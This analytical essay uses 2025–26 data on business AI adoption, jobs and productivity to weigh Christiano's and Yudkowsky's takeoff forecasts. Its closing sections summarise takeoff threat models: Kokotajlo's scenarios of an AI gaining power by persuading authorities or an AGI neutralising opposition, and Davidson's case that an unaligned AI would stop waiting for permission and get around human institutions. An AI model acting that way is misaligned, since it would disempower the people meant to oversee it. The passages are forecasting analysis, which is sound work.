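Very small firms use AI less than large ones, even though their owners can usually start using a chatbot the same afternoon they decide to. In the BTOS, which leaves out people who work alone, 18 percent of firms with one to four employees used AI in the winter of 2025–26, compared with 31 percent of firms with 250 or more. The U.S. Census Bureau also found that use grew significantly between December 2025 and May 2026 only among firms with at least 20 employees. Small firms provide most of the survey's answers, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain why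 they showed no significant growth.

Many small firms are restaurants, garages and hair salons, so these figures partly compare different kinds of work. But very large firms were still ahead within information, professional services and finance. Bonney and colleagues found that 50 to 60 percent of them used AI. Among all firms in those industries, the share was 30 to 38 percent.

But a yes-or-no question favours large firms. If each employee has a 15 percent chance of using AI in a way that leads the firm to answer yes, independently of the others, a firm with three employees will answer yes about 39 percent of the time:

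1 − 0.85³ ≈ 0.39

A firm with 1,000 employees would be almost certain to answer yes. By that standard, 50 to 60 percent is a rather low rate for very large firms. The same problem affects Indeed Hiring Lab's finding that half of the top 1 percent of employers by number of job advertisements had adopted AI, while few smaller ones had. It measured adoption by whether a firm's advertisements mention AI, and a firm with thousands of advertisements has many more chances to mention it than a firm with a few.

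Figures for individual workers avoid this problem, and they show at most a modest advantage for small organisations. Henseke found that workplace size made no clear difference to whether European workers in jobs that suit AI used it, but that education, analytical work and having a say in decisions at work all did. However, the study of ChatGPT Enterprise found that larger customers used the product less per employee, as we would expect if friction limited use.

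Start-ups fit the friction explanation better. In the first months of the BTOS, the youngest firms were two and a half times as likely to use AI as the oldest, and they have less old software and fewer settled habits to change. But many founders start a company because they have seen a use for a new technology, so start-ups also have more need for it.

An industry's use of AI seems to depend a good deal more on how much of its work consists of text and data than on how many rules apply to it. Finance is among the most heavily regulated industries, yet 30 percent of its firms used AI that winter, not far below the 34 percent in professional services and 38 percent in information. Only 9 percent of construction firms used AI, though they need no regulator's permission to use a chatbot in the office.

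AI use also varies widely among small firms. AEO's *The Main Street AI Paradox* found that 19.3 percent of small businesses with a website or social media presence used AI, compared with 2.8 percent of those without. Layers of approval can't explain this sevenfold gap, because most small businesses have none. A firm without a website may lack the digital records and skills that make AI easy to use, which would be friction, or it may do little desk work and so have less need for AI.

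Software teams are the best-known fast adopters, but comparing them with slower adopters can't separate the effects of friction, product quality and need. Programmers can often install a coding agent with few formalities. The models are also unusually good at code, and programmers write code all day and can check it by running it. A better test would compare programmers at banks with programmers at start-ups, since both groups do similar work and can buy the same models. If the bank programmers used AI half as much, friction would be the likely reason.

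The comparisons count against one version of the friction explanation, that internal approvals and old systems are the main reason most firms answer no to the BTOS, because too many firms with neither also answer no. Those firms may have no need for AI, or the products may be too weak for them, and the comparisons don't show which. A much better model would help separate the two explanations. If plumbers started using AI once it could reliably diagnose a boiler from a photograph, the earlier products had been too weak for them.

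Friction is a more plausible explanation for why large firms that use AI use it so lightly. These firms have plenty of suitable work, but their lawyers, security teams and old databases slow them down. The low use among medical secretaries, despite all their paperwork, is probably an example.

None of these comparisons measures friction outside the firm. A two-person biotechnology start-up can adopt a new model in an afternoon, then wait years for permission to sell the drug that the model helped to design. A survey of AI use would count the start-up as a user but would not record the delay. Most of Yudkowsky's examples were of friction outside the firm.

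## Effects on output, productivity and jobs

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about what AI would do to the economy, so adoption is relevant to their forecasts only to the extent that it changes what firms produce or how many people they need. Most managers say it has changed neither so far. Danish wage records suggest that some of them may be overlooking an effect on hiring, though one too small to change national employment.

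### What executives report

"Firm Data on AI" is the broadest survey of managers. Yotzov and colleagues put the same questions to nearly 6,000 executives between November 2025 and January 2026. They used four existing panels: the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty and one each from the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia. The American and British panels recruit by telephone and don't pay participants, which helps keep out the impostors that paid online surveys of executives can attract in large numbers.

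Although 69 percent of the firms used some kind of AI, the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Twenty-eight percent of the executives did not use it in a typical week, and 7 percent used it for more than five hours.

Yotzov and colleagues then asked executives how AI had affected their firms over the past three years. They could choose no impact, or a small (under 5 percent) or large (over 5 percent) impact in either direction. More than 90 percent chose no impact on employment, and 89 percent chose no impact on productivity, which the survey defined as sales per employee. To calculate averages, the researchers counted a small impact as 2.5 percent and a large one as 7.5 percent. By this method, AI had raised productivity by an average of about 0.29 percent over the three years and left employment almost unchanged.

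These averages are probably a little low. An executive whose firm gained half a percent from AI would very likely answer "no impact", since nobody can estimate that precisely what sales would have been without it. If every firm in the 89 percent had gained half a percent, the average would be about 0.7 percent instead of 0.29. But few executives would overlook a gain of 10 percent, so the survey is good evidence that large effects were rare.

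The same executives predicted that over the next three years AI would raise productivity by 1.4 percent on average, nearly five times the gain they reported for the previous three, while raising output by 0.8 percent and cutting employment by 0.7 percent. American executives expected the largest productivity gain, 2.25 percent. But about 60 percent of all the executives expected no effect on productivity, and slightly more expected none on employment. American employees who answered the same questions thought AI would raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

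These panels have forecast their own firms' sales and staffing a year ahead quite accurately, so their predictions about AI deserve some weight. But a firm with a full order book can predict next year's sales more easily than the effects of a technology that keeps changing.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions in a survey of 734 executives. Most firms used AI in shallow ways, mainly through subscriptions, and companies expected small declines in employment. The researchers also found a "productivity paradox", as with earlier general-purpose technologies. They thought the likely reason was that the extra revenue takes time to arrive.

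Executives sound more confident about AI when talking to investors than when answering surveys. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that companies discussing productivity on earnings calls increasingly mention AI, even though its effects are unclear in the aggregate data. Executives on those calls have an incentive to support the share price, so their answers to a central bank's survey are probably more reliable.

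### The Census answers on employment

In both BTOS supplements, the Census Bureau asked how AI had affected a business's total employment in the previous six months. Tabarrok reports that in the winter of 2025–26, 2.3 percent of firms using AI said it had increased employment, 2.0 percent said it had decreased it, and 95.7 percent reported no change. Two years earlier, the figures were 2.8, 2.6 and 94.6 percent. About 18 percent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, so fewer than one American firm in 100 reported an effect in either direction.

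The small surplus of increases over decreases does not mean that AI created jobs, because the figures count firms and not posts.

Most American firms are also too small to report a modest change in headcount, since a firm with four employees can't shrink by 2 percent. But Tabarrok found similar answers from firms of every size, and weighting the answers by employment made almost no difference, so this is not a serious objection. The information sector was the only one in which fewer than 92 percent of users reported no change.

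A harder problem is that managers may not notice jobs they never create. If an accounts clerk leaves and the remaining clerks cope with the help of a chatbot, the owner may think they are coping because business is slow. The Danish study avoids this problem because it does not rely on managers' opinions about AI's effects.

### Danish firms that adopted AI in 2023

Denmark's central bank published *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) in September 2026. The study combined an official survey of firms' technology use with a monthly register of every wage payment in the country. The survey had included AI questions since 2022. Eurostat dropped its own AI questions that year, but Statistics Denmark kept asking them, so the researchers could identify firms that first used AI in 2023.

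Firms that adopt AI tend to be larger and to employ more educated workers than other firms, so directly comparing staff numbers would be misleading. The researchers instead extended each firm's employment trend from 2021 and 2022 and measured how far its actual employment departed from that trend. They then compared these differences between adopters and firms in the same industry that reported no AI use.

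Two years after adopting AI, firms were 6 percent further below their paths than other firms. By late 2025 the gap was 11 percent.

Employment at the Danish adopters fell 11 percent behind because they hired fewer people, not because they laid people off. Suppose two firms each had 50 employees at the end of 2022 and had been growing by 4 percent a year. If one keeps growing at that rate and the other stays at 50, the first will have about 56 employees three years later. The second will be 11 percent behind, although nobody there has lost a job. Something like this seems to have happened in Denmark. Wages were not affected.

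All of the shortfall was at firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent employees, which were about 15 percent below their earlier trend. Large adopters stayed on trend but moved some employment out of the occupations most exposed to AI. Across all adopters, employment was about 25 percent below trend in exposed occupations and 7 percent below in others. It fell most among young, university-educated workers.

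Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. A firm's use of AI and its hiring may both follow from the same plan, such as cutting costs. Their method also depends on 2021 and 2022 being a fair guide to later years. If adopters had hired unusually fast during the recovery from the pandemic and then returned to a normal pace, they would have fallen steadily further behind their old paths even without AI. Adopters and other firms tracked their paths almost identically before 2023, but this is only mildly reassuring because the researchers had fitted the paths to those years. The concentration in exposed occupations is better evidence that AI played a part, although firms may have over-hired programmers and analysts in the boom.

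The Danish result may be compatible with the Census answers. A gap of 11 percent that opens over nearly three years grows by about 2 percentage points every six months, or one person in a firm of 50. An owner who fills one fewer vacancy than planned could honestly tell the Census Bureau that AI had not changed the firm's employment.

### Why total employment in Denmark barely moves

The firms that fell behind employ too few people to noticeably affect the national total. They are small and adopted AI early, when only 15 percent of surveyed firms used it. If they employ 4 percent of Danish workers, a 15 percent employment shortfall at these firms would equal 0.6 percent of national employment, spread over nearly three years. Ordinary fluctuations in hiring could easily hide a shortfall of that size.

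Even that would overstate the loss, because people these firms did not hire could find work elsewhere. Signe Krogstrup, one of the central bank's governors, thinks they did, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026). She called the long-term effect highly uncertain, since AI could also lead to new businesses and new kinds of job.

Danish industries that are more exposed to AI lost employment relative to others, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that relative decline to AI adoption. The rest arises because exposed industries contain more firms that were shrinking whether or not they used AI.

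Danmarks Nationalbank's *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026) puts the share of Danish firms using AI at 59 percent. If the recent adopters hire less, as the early adopters did, the effect should start to show in national employment within a few years, unless other employers take on the workers. But the recent adopters may respond differently, because the firms that adopted AI in 2023 perhaps had the most work that it could take over.

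### Other European evidence on jobs

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard also used Danish administrative records but found much smaller effects. The earnings and hours of workers who took up AI chatbots changed no differently from those of other workers. The only shift they detected was that adopters were somewhat more likely to have switched occupations, often to IT support or clerical work. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers.

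The two sets of results mostly concern different people. When a firm stops recruiting, employees who already use chatbots there lose nothing. The harm falls on the graduates it would have hired, who never appear among its chatbot users. The dates may also matter. Yotzov and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Humlum and Vestergaard of near-zero effects in 2024, for both workers and workplaces. The gap in the central bank's study was still fairly small that year and came only from the smaller firms, though a gap of a few percent is still somewhat at odds with an estimate near zero.

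Elsewhere in Europe, AI even seems to have had a positive effect on employment so far among firms that use it, according to a European Central Bank study described in Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe ECB study finds* (2026). Firms that used AI to cut labour costs did hire less and lay off more, but only 15 percent of users gave this as one of their reasons. Companies that planned to invest in AI were also more likely to expect to grow. But growing companies have more money to spend on new technology, so AI may not have caused their growth.

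European data also show larger productivity gains than executives report. *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, a study published by the Bank for International Settlements, estimates that adopting AI raises a firm's output per worker by 4 percent on average in the short run, without changing employment. Medium and large firms gained most. The gain came from capital deepening, meaning that each worker had more equipment and software to work with.

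It is doubtful whether that estimate applies to American firms that buy a chatbot subscription and change nothing else. Baslandze and colleagues found that capital per worker rose little at the typical firm. Even if the estimate did apply, and the adopters employed about a third of American workers, the national gain would be a one-time increase of about 1.3 percent.

### From hours saved to national productivity

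Labour productivity is output per hour worked. The RPS data on time saved give a rough estimate of how much AI has added to it:

gain in productivity = share of workers using AI × share of their hours saved × share of saved time turned into output

In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2 percent of workers had used generative AI for their job in the previous week, and it saved them about 5.5 percent of their hours. If they had turned all the saved time into extra output, the gain would be:

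0.392 × 0.055 × 1 ≈ 2.2 percent

This is the total gain since generative AI appeared, so it is not comparable to a yearly growth rate. The yearly contribution is the amount the total rises each year. Time saved rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent of all work hours in the year and a half after late 2024, or about half a percentage point a year.

The last term in the formula is the least certain. A paralegal who drafts a contract two hours faster may start on another one, do a more careful job, or go home early. The draft may also wait longer for the partner who has to check it. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out that some estimates assume workers use all the time they save productively.

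Comparing the RPS with the executives' answers gives a very rough estimate of how much of the saved time firms turn into output. American, British and German executives reported average productivity gains of 0.24 to 0.29 percent over three years. At about that time, American workers were saving between 1.4 and 2.2 percent of all work hours. If both groups were right, firms had turned between a tenth and a fifth of the saved time into output. The true share may be higher, because executives round small gains down to zero.

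| Share of saved time turned into output | Total gain in productivity | Addition to yearly growth since late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.2% | 0.5 points |
| 50% | 1.1% | 0.25 points |
| 15% | 0.3% | Less than 0.1 points |

Workers may also misjudge how much time they save. A second survey, by Yotzov and colleagues, suggests a lower figure. In December 2025, American employees reported using AI for about 1.8 hours a week on average. If they saved roughly one hour for every three hours of use, as in the RPS, they would save 0.6 hours a week, or 1.5 percent of a 40-hour week.

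Other omissions lower the estimate. The formula doesn't count better work done in the same time. It also treats every hour as equally valuable, although an hour of a software developer's time usually produces more than an hour of a waiter's, and developers use AI far more. Finally, it misses much of the time that coding agents save the heaviest users. None of these omissions seems likely to make the national total several times larger, because the heaviest users are still a small part of the workforce.

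The low share of saved time that turns into output could itself be a kind of friction. A firm has to reassign people or take on more business before small time savings increase its output, and most adopters have done neither. If the J-curve explanation is right, the gains will come once firms make these changes.

### Current US productivity and output

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), US productivity, measured as output per hour in the nonfarm business sector (most of the private economy), rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest rate since 2020. It was 2.4 percent higher than a year earlier, with output up 2.6 percent and hours worked up only 0.2 percent.

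The yearly figure is better to use because quarterly rates fluctuate and statisticians revise them. The Bureau's first estimate for the same quarter was 3.6 percent.

Over a longer period, productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019. That is much faster than the 1.5 percent a year of the previous business cycle, which began in 2007, but about the same as the 2.2 percent average since 1947. The period of faster growth is measured from three years before ChatGPT's release.

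Gross domestic product (GDP), the broadest measure of output, also grew fast in the third quarter. It rose at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, up from 2.2 percent in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The agency had first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4 percent. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment, which was driven by AI infrastructure construction and software.

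AI is therefore already raising demand in the economy, but mainly through what companies spend on building it. A data centre adds to GDP during construction, even if no one later finds a use for its computers. Spending on imported chips adds much less, since imports are subtracted from GDP. The source of growth doesn't matter for Christiano's doubling test, which counts all output. But investment is poor evidence about how hard AI is to deploy, because it reflects what investors expect businesses to do with AI, and many of those businesses haven't done it yet.

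### What economists attribute to AI

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence up to about June 2026 and judged that the use of AI had so far had only small effects on national productivity. They think the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They also found small and somewhat mixed effects on the labour market, with some signs of harm to people early in their careers. AI's influence was clearer to them in investment, AI companies' revenue and the prices of data-centre parts, which had risen enough to push up headline inflation. They expect large effects on productivity in time.

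The economics blogger aleximas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the productivity gains found in studies of individual tasks and firms were not yet showing up in national statistics. In March 2026, after a large upward revision to those statistics, aleximas changed position and saw signs of AI's effect in them.

The calculation from hours saved helps explain why the same statistics can support both readings. It puts AI's contribution to yearly productivity growth at between less than a tenth of a percentage point and half a point. Productivity grew 2.4 percent over the past year, compared with an average of 2.2 percent a year since 1947. Growth often changes by more than half a point for reasons unrelated to AI, so AI could have added half a point, offset by weakness elsewhere, or almost nothing.

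According to official data, output per hour at non-financial corporations rose 5.0 percent over the year, about twice as fast as in the nonfarm business sector as a whole. A single year of unusually fast growth is weak evidence of a new trend, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics does not attribute the rise to AI or any other cause. Still, if a fairly small number of large companies were beginning to transform their output, the effect might appear first in this series. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the same year.

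### The growth that a four-year doubling requires

If world output grows at a constant yearly rate g, the four-year doubling in Christiano's test means:

(1 + g)⁴ = 2, so g = 2^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 18.9 percent

The same formula gives 9.1 percent for the eight-year doubling in the milder version of his forecast. The table compares these rates with the American figures.

| Growth | Yearly rate | Years to double |
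|---|---|---|
| US nonfarm business output, year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.6% | 27 |
| US GDP, third quarter of 2026, if the rate lasted | 4.3% | 16 |
| Eight-year doubling | 9.1% | 8 |
| Four-year doubling | 18.9% | 4 |
| One-year doubling | 100% | 1 |

World output grows at about the same pace as US output. To double in four years, it would have to grow about seven times as fast as the latest annual US rate. AI would have to add about 16 percentage points to annual growth, more than 30 times the half point it could be adding if workers turned every saved hour into output.

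Economists' forecasts for AI also fall far short of this. Yotzov and colleagues cite Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise US total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and capital can't account for, by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. They contrast it with Briggs and Kodnani's forecast that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years. In *Kunstig intelligens kan løfte produktiviteten i dansk økonomi*, Abildgren and Jensen calculated scenarios for Denmark in which AI adds between 0.1 and 1.0 points a year. Adding the highest of these figures, 1.5 points, to recent American growth would shorten the doubling time from 27 years to about 17.

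These forecasts mostly extend what AI can do for today's firms, whereas Christiano had much more capable systems in mind and gave no date by which the doubling had to begin. But they show how little wider adoption could achieve by itself. If every American worker used generative AI, saved the same 5.5 percent of hours as current users, and turned all the saved time into output, productivity would be 5.5 percent higher than without AI. An economy doubling in four years would grow by that much in less than four months.

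## Which forecast the evidence favours

World output has not yet doubled within four years, let alone one, so nobody can yet tell whether Christiano's forecast is right. The record of business adoption can still favour his forecast or Yudkowsky's, depending on which makes the record's findings more likely.

### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a finding if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Multiplying someone's earlier odds by this ratio gives the odds they should hold after seeing the finding.

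Suppose someone thinks the two forecasts are equally likely, and then learns that few firms have reorganised around AI. They judge that this had a 60 percent chance of happening if the friction forecast is right and a 40 percent chance if the gradualist forecast is right. These numbers are purely illustrative:

1:1 × (0.60 ÷ 0.40) = 1.5:1 in favour of friction

Their confidence in the friction forecast should rise from 50 to 60 percent. If the finding had been 90 percent likely under both forecasts, the ratio of the two probabilities would be 1 and their confidence should not change, however well the finding fits the forecast they favour.

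A forecast that allows many outcomes spreads its probability over all of them, so any one outcome supports it less than it supports a forecast that predicted that outcome specifically. In the table, "expected" means that the forecast made the finding likely in advance, and "allowed" means only that the finding does not contradict the forecast. The last column is a rough judgement.

| Finding | Gradualist forecast | Friction forecast | AI as normal technology | Which of the two forecasts gains |
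|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use has grown steadily without major deregulation | Expected | Allowed | Expected, if perhaps more slowly | Gradualist, modestly |
| Most use is shallow | Allowed | Expected | Expected | Friction, modestly |
| Output is near its old trend | Allowed, unless AGI is close | Expected | Expected | Friction, by an amount that depends on when AGI comes |
| AI solves famous mathematical problems while about a quarter of US firms report any use | Allowed, with some strain | Expected in outline | Expected in outline | Friction, modestly |

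### Growth in use without deregulation

Firms' odds of using AI have grown by about half to two thirds a year, and firms did not have to wait for governments to relax their rules. Christiano expected the value of AI to climb gradually in many industries. Yudkowsky also thought widespread use was possible, but he didn't predict it, so this evidence favours Christiano's forecast.

He gains only modestly because people mostly use AI for writing, editing and looking things up, which don't require government approval. Yudkowsky's examples were houses, vaccines and self-driving cars, which a government has to approve. The growth in use therefore counts much more against the "reluctance" on Yudkowsky's list of obstacles than against the regulation.

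It is harder to tell which forecast AI revenue favours. Christiano suggested that revenue from Codex would start below $10 million in 2021 and double each year, which implies less than $320 million in 2026. By the end of 2025, Anthropic's total revenue had reached an annual rate of $9–10 billion. Christiano's numbers would be a good guide to the industry only if coding tools made up a tiny part of that. Faster growth is consistent with the view that weaker AI will matter a great deal, but Yudkowsky had picked coding tools as a likely place for a sudden jump in revenue.

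Narayanan and Kapoor can explain the spread of AI about as well as Christiano can. The decades they forecast are mainly the time organisations need to change how they work, and a firm can buy an AI subscription long before it makes those changes.

### The Christiano–Byrnes exchange

In 2023 Christiano complained that people who expect a fast takeoff do not take responsibility for their predictions. He compared fast and slow takeoff by how much general AI systems would earn before explosive growth began. He reasoned that they would earn tens of trillions of dollars a year if takeoff is slow, but could earn almost any smaller amount if it is fast. He put the range for a fast takeoff at $10 million to $10 trillion. The low end corresponds to ten people working in a basement, and the high end is just short of what he expected himself.

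That range covers six factors of ten, and Christiano supposed that the fast view gives each of them the same probability. Every time revenue passes another factor of ten and no explosion follows, the fast view has used up a sixth of its range:

share used up = (log₁₀ of yearly revenue in dollars − 7) ÷ 6

likelihood ratio in favour of slow takeoff = 1 ÷ (1 − share used up)

The ratio is 1.5 at $1 billion, Christiano's guess for 2023, and 3 at $100 billion. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 459*, quotes a preliminary estimate that the US "AI economy" was worth about $250 billion in 2025, which would make the ratio nearly 4. The estimate may cover more than Christiano meant by revenue, so 3 is probably safer.

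Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects a fast takeoff, replied that his view implies no prediction about today's systems. He did not think large language models were an early form of AGI, so he saw no reason why their earnings should be evidence of how suddenly AGI would arrive. He compared his view to the law of conservation of energy, which is not wrong just because it doesn't give the half-life of tritium. He would forecast chatbots' earnings from what they can do and how large the markets are. Translation alone was supposedly worth about $60 billion a year, so he thought it had long been obvious that AI short of AGI could earn more than $1 billion.

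Byrnes had a point about the arithmetic. Christiano chose the even spread himself, and a fast-takeoff believer who put most of the probability between $1 trillion and $10 trillion would have lost almost nothing so far. But Christiano had a good answer to the claim that the fast-takeoff view makes no prediction. If lesser systems transform the world before AGI arrives, then takeoff was slow, whatever AGI does afterwards, so anyone who predicts a fast takeoff also predicts that lesser systems will not do this. Byrnes suggested that such systems might become as important as the internet and then level off, which would be a large effect by everyday standards but would not much change how to prepare for AGI.

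Christiano acknowledged one way to expect a fast takeoff without making any claim about current AI. Someone might think AGI is coming so soon that lesser systems won't have time to grow.

Yudkowsky's forecast is easier to judge than Byrnes's because Yudkowsky said what would happen in the years before AGI. He predicted that output would stay on its trend, and an AI economy of $250 billion easily fits that prediction because it is less than 1 percent of US output. Christiano's calculation is evidence against sudden takeoff in general, but it is very little evidence against friction.

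### Shallow use

Generative AI assisted about 6 percent of US work hours in the second quarter of 2026, and few firms had built new workflows around it. Yudkowsky expected use to be too shallow to transform the economy, but Narayanan and Kapoor described this outcome more closely. They distinguished access to AI from use of it, and explained why firms would reorganise their work later still. Shallow use is therefore no reason to prefer Yudkowsky's view to theirs.

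Christiano can treat shallow use as an early stage. How much it counts against his forecast depends on why use is shallow. If the AI on sale is too weak to do more, as Patel argued in 2025, then its small effects are what Christiano would predict. If it could do far more than firms let it do, shallow use counts more against his forecast. Friction looks like a good explanation for light use at large firms with plenty of suitable work, but a poor one for many small firms, so the finding supports Yudkowsky's forecast without counting heavily against Christiano's.

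Hours of use per worker fit Christiano's forecast less well. They stayed flat from late 2024 to mid-2026 while the models improved a lot. The averages may hide some growth, but someone who expected better AI to become a steadily larger part of people's jobs would have hoped for a clearer increase by now.

### Output near trend and the unknown date of AGI

Yudkowsky and *AI as Normal Technology* both predicted that output would stay near its trend at this stage. Christiano expected it to leave the trend before the most powerful AI arrives, but nobody knows when that will be. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045.

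These forecasts are also unstable. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's founder, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

What output near trend implies for Christiano's forecast depends heavily on the date. His forecast is correct only if world output finishes doubling over a four-year period before it starts to double in a single year. The table shows what this would require for three illustrative dates.

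| World output first doubles in one year | Latest period for the four-year doubling | What the test would require |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 2025–2028 | Growth of nearly 40 percent a year in 2027 and 2028 |
| 2031 | 2027–2030 | Growth averaging 19 percent a year from January 2027 |
| 2041 | 2037–2040 | Nothing unusual before 2037 |

The requirement for 2031 is less demanding than it looks, because growth could accelerate. Annual growth of 5, 10, 25 and 40 percent over four years would also double output, and the first year would look like little more than a strong boom. So someone who expects explosive growth by 2029 should think that Christiano's forecast is close to failing, but output in 2026 is almost no evidence either way for someone who expects it in the 2040s.

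Output near trend also adds little to the evidence from shallow use, because workers who save about 2 percent of their hours could not have pushed the economy far off trend under either forecast. Giving both shallow use and near-trend output full weight as evidence of friction would mostly count the same fact twice.

GDP may miss some of AI's economic effect. The researchers whom Clark quotes estimate that the US AI economy is growing by roughly 2,600 percent a year after adjusting for quality, and that conventional statistics miss most of this growth. But that figure probably reflects how fast AI is getting better and cheaper, and isn't evidence that the firms buying AI produce much more with it.

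### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, doubts that economic output is the right thing to watch. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argues that people worried about AI should care about the "point of no return", when humanity loses most of its ability to reduce the danger. He thinks this point could easily come years before growth speeds up, though it could also come afterwards.

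One reason is that gaining power may be quicker than transforming an economy. Someone has to design and test new products and robots and build factories before output rises much. To gain power, a dangerous AI might only need to persuade the authorities to keep ignoring the few people who want it stopped. The first very capable systems could also be too expensive to replace ordinary workers. A political faction might pay a million dollars a day for an AI adviser, but nobody would pay that much for an AI to answer customer complaints.

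Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and other peoples could do little to reverse this. Yet world output was roughly on the path it had followed since antiquity, and growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the comparison, but it shows that power can change hands long before economic growth speeds up.

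He also describes two futures in which Christiano's test would be misleading. In one, new AI takes several years to deploy. Everyone can see the progress in research, and smaller accidents give people a chance to learn. But the economy lags so far behind the research that growth jumps from 3 percent a year to 300 percent, with no period at 30 percent in between. This would count as a fast takeoff under the test, although people had the warning that a slow one is supposed to give.

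In the other future, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI soon neutralises its opposition, but it is too expensive and too restricted to transform the economy at once. Output then doubles over four years before it doubles in a single year. This would count as slow under the test, even though there was no warning.

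These are good reasons not to treat ordinary growth as a sign of safety. But Christiano and Yudkowsky both chose to make predictions about output, so their forecasts should still be judged on it.

### Famous theorems and ordinary firms

By November 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. That autumn, about a quarter of American firms reported using any AI in the previous two weeks.

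Christiano and Yudkowsky recorded predictions about whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky thought it more likely than Christiano did. Christiano wrote that if he lost, he might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, because losing would suggest to him that takeoff was "limited by sociological facts and engineering effort" rather than following from a slow, smooth improvement in machine learning. Two AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

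His odds of a hard takeoff would have gone from 3:7 to 1:1, a likelihood ratio of 7 ÷ 3, or about 2.3. This is one of the few cases in the dispute where a participant stated the size of an update before seeing the result. But the result concerned how fast AI would improve at mathematics, not how fast businesses would use it.

The contrast with ordinary firms fits Yudkowsky's view of technology advancing far ahead of its effects. It fits Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast equally well, since they expected slow effects even if capabilities kept advancing quickly. Christiano's forecast is also compatible with it, but he expected an AI nearly as good as the best one to have nearly as large an effect.

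How much this weakens his position depends on whether mathematics is a good guide to other work. A proof starts from a precise statement and needs no customer records, and a computer program can check every step. An insurance claim may depend on a phone call that nobody wrote down. Davidson listed the ease of checking an answer among the features that could let AI automate some tasks long before others. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) reports that models still struggle with complex real-world tasks, and lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

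Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) raises a similar doubt about physical work. The best-known trend in AI's abilities is based mainly on software engineering, and nobody knows whether it extends to jobs that involve acting in the physical world or collecting data from it. Even if robots improved just as quickly, factories would still have to build them.

If AI can prove theorems but cannot run an accounts department, it is not yet the slightly weaker version of a very powerful AI that Christiano had in mind, and the firms that ignore it may be right to do so. In that case, the contrast supports the forecast of friction only for work that AI can already do well, and no survey records how much of that work firms still do without AI.

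Together, the four findings should change people's views by different amounts, depending on when they expect explosive growth. Someone who expects it within about three years should now think that Yudkowsky's forecast of ordinary output until the end is clearly the better one. Someone who expects it in the 2040s should change their view only a little, because the evidence from growing use roughly offsets the evidence from shallow use, and the test is still many years away.

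### Friction without a sudden jump in capability

Even strong evidence that economic obstacles slow AI's adoption would not show that AI's abilities will jump. A commenter on *Heretical thoughts on AI*, a discussion of why AI might do little for the economy, made this point against people who were coming to expect a discontinuous takeoff. Such obstacles are a reason to expect a slow takeoff to have no economic consequences, but they are not evidence of how quickly the AI itself will improve.

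Davidson likewise distinguishes a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact. He guesses that the first will take about three years. If people manage to align the AI, he expects its actual use to take about ten years to grow from 20 percent to over 95 percent of economic tasks. His reasons are that new technologies usually take a long time to deploy, workers and organisations that stand to lose will resist, and most people will be wary of handing decisions to a machine.

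If the AI is not aligned, Davidson expects the order to reverse, so that AI's impact can grow faster than its abilities. At first, human decisions about deployment limit what AI does. Once AI systems can disempower humanity and realise it, they no longer have to wait for permission. This is the sudden ending Yudkowsky predicts, but it does not require a sudden improvement in AI. An AI that improves by the same small amount every month will still, in some particular month, become able to get around the institutions in its way.

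Friction can therefore make the end more abrupt even if AI progress is perfectly smooth. Adoption data are evidence about how much the economy will change before that point, but not about whether AI will reach it in one leap or many small steps.

Davidson gives roughly a 15 percent chance that AI will be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when some AI first becomes able to disempower humanity. He calls this number especially shaky. He estimates that $3 trillion corresponds to automating only about 6 percent of cognitive tasks. Friction in deployment could keep the figure that low, but so could leading AI companies choosing to use their best systems for research rather than sell them. Adoption would then be low because supply was limited, even though customers might have been willing to buy.

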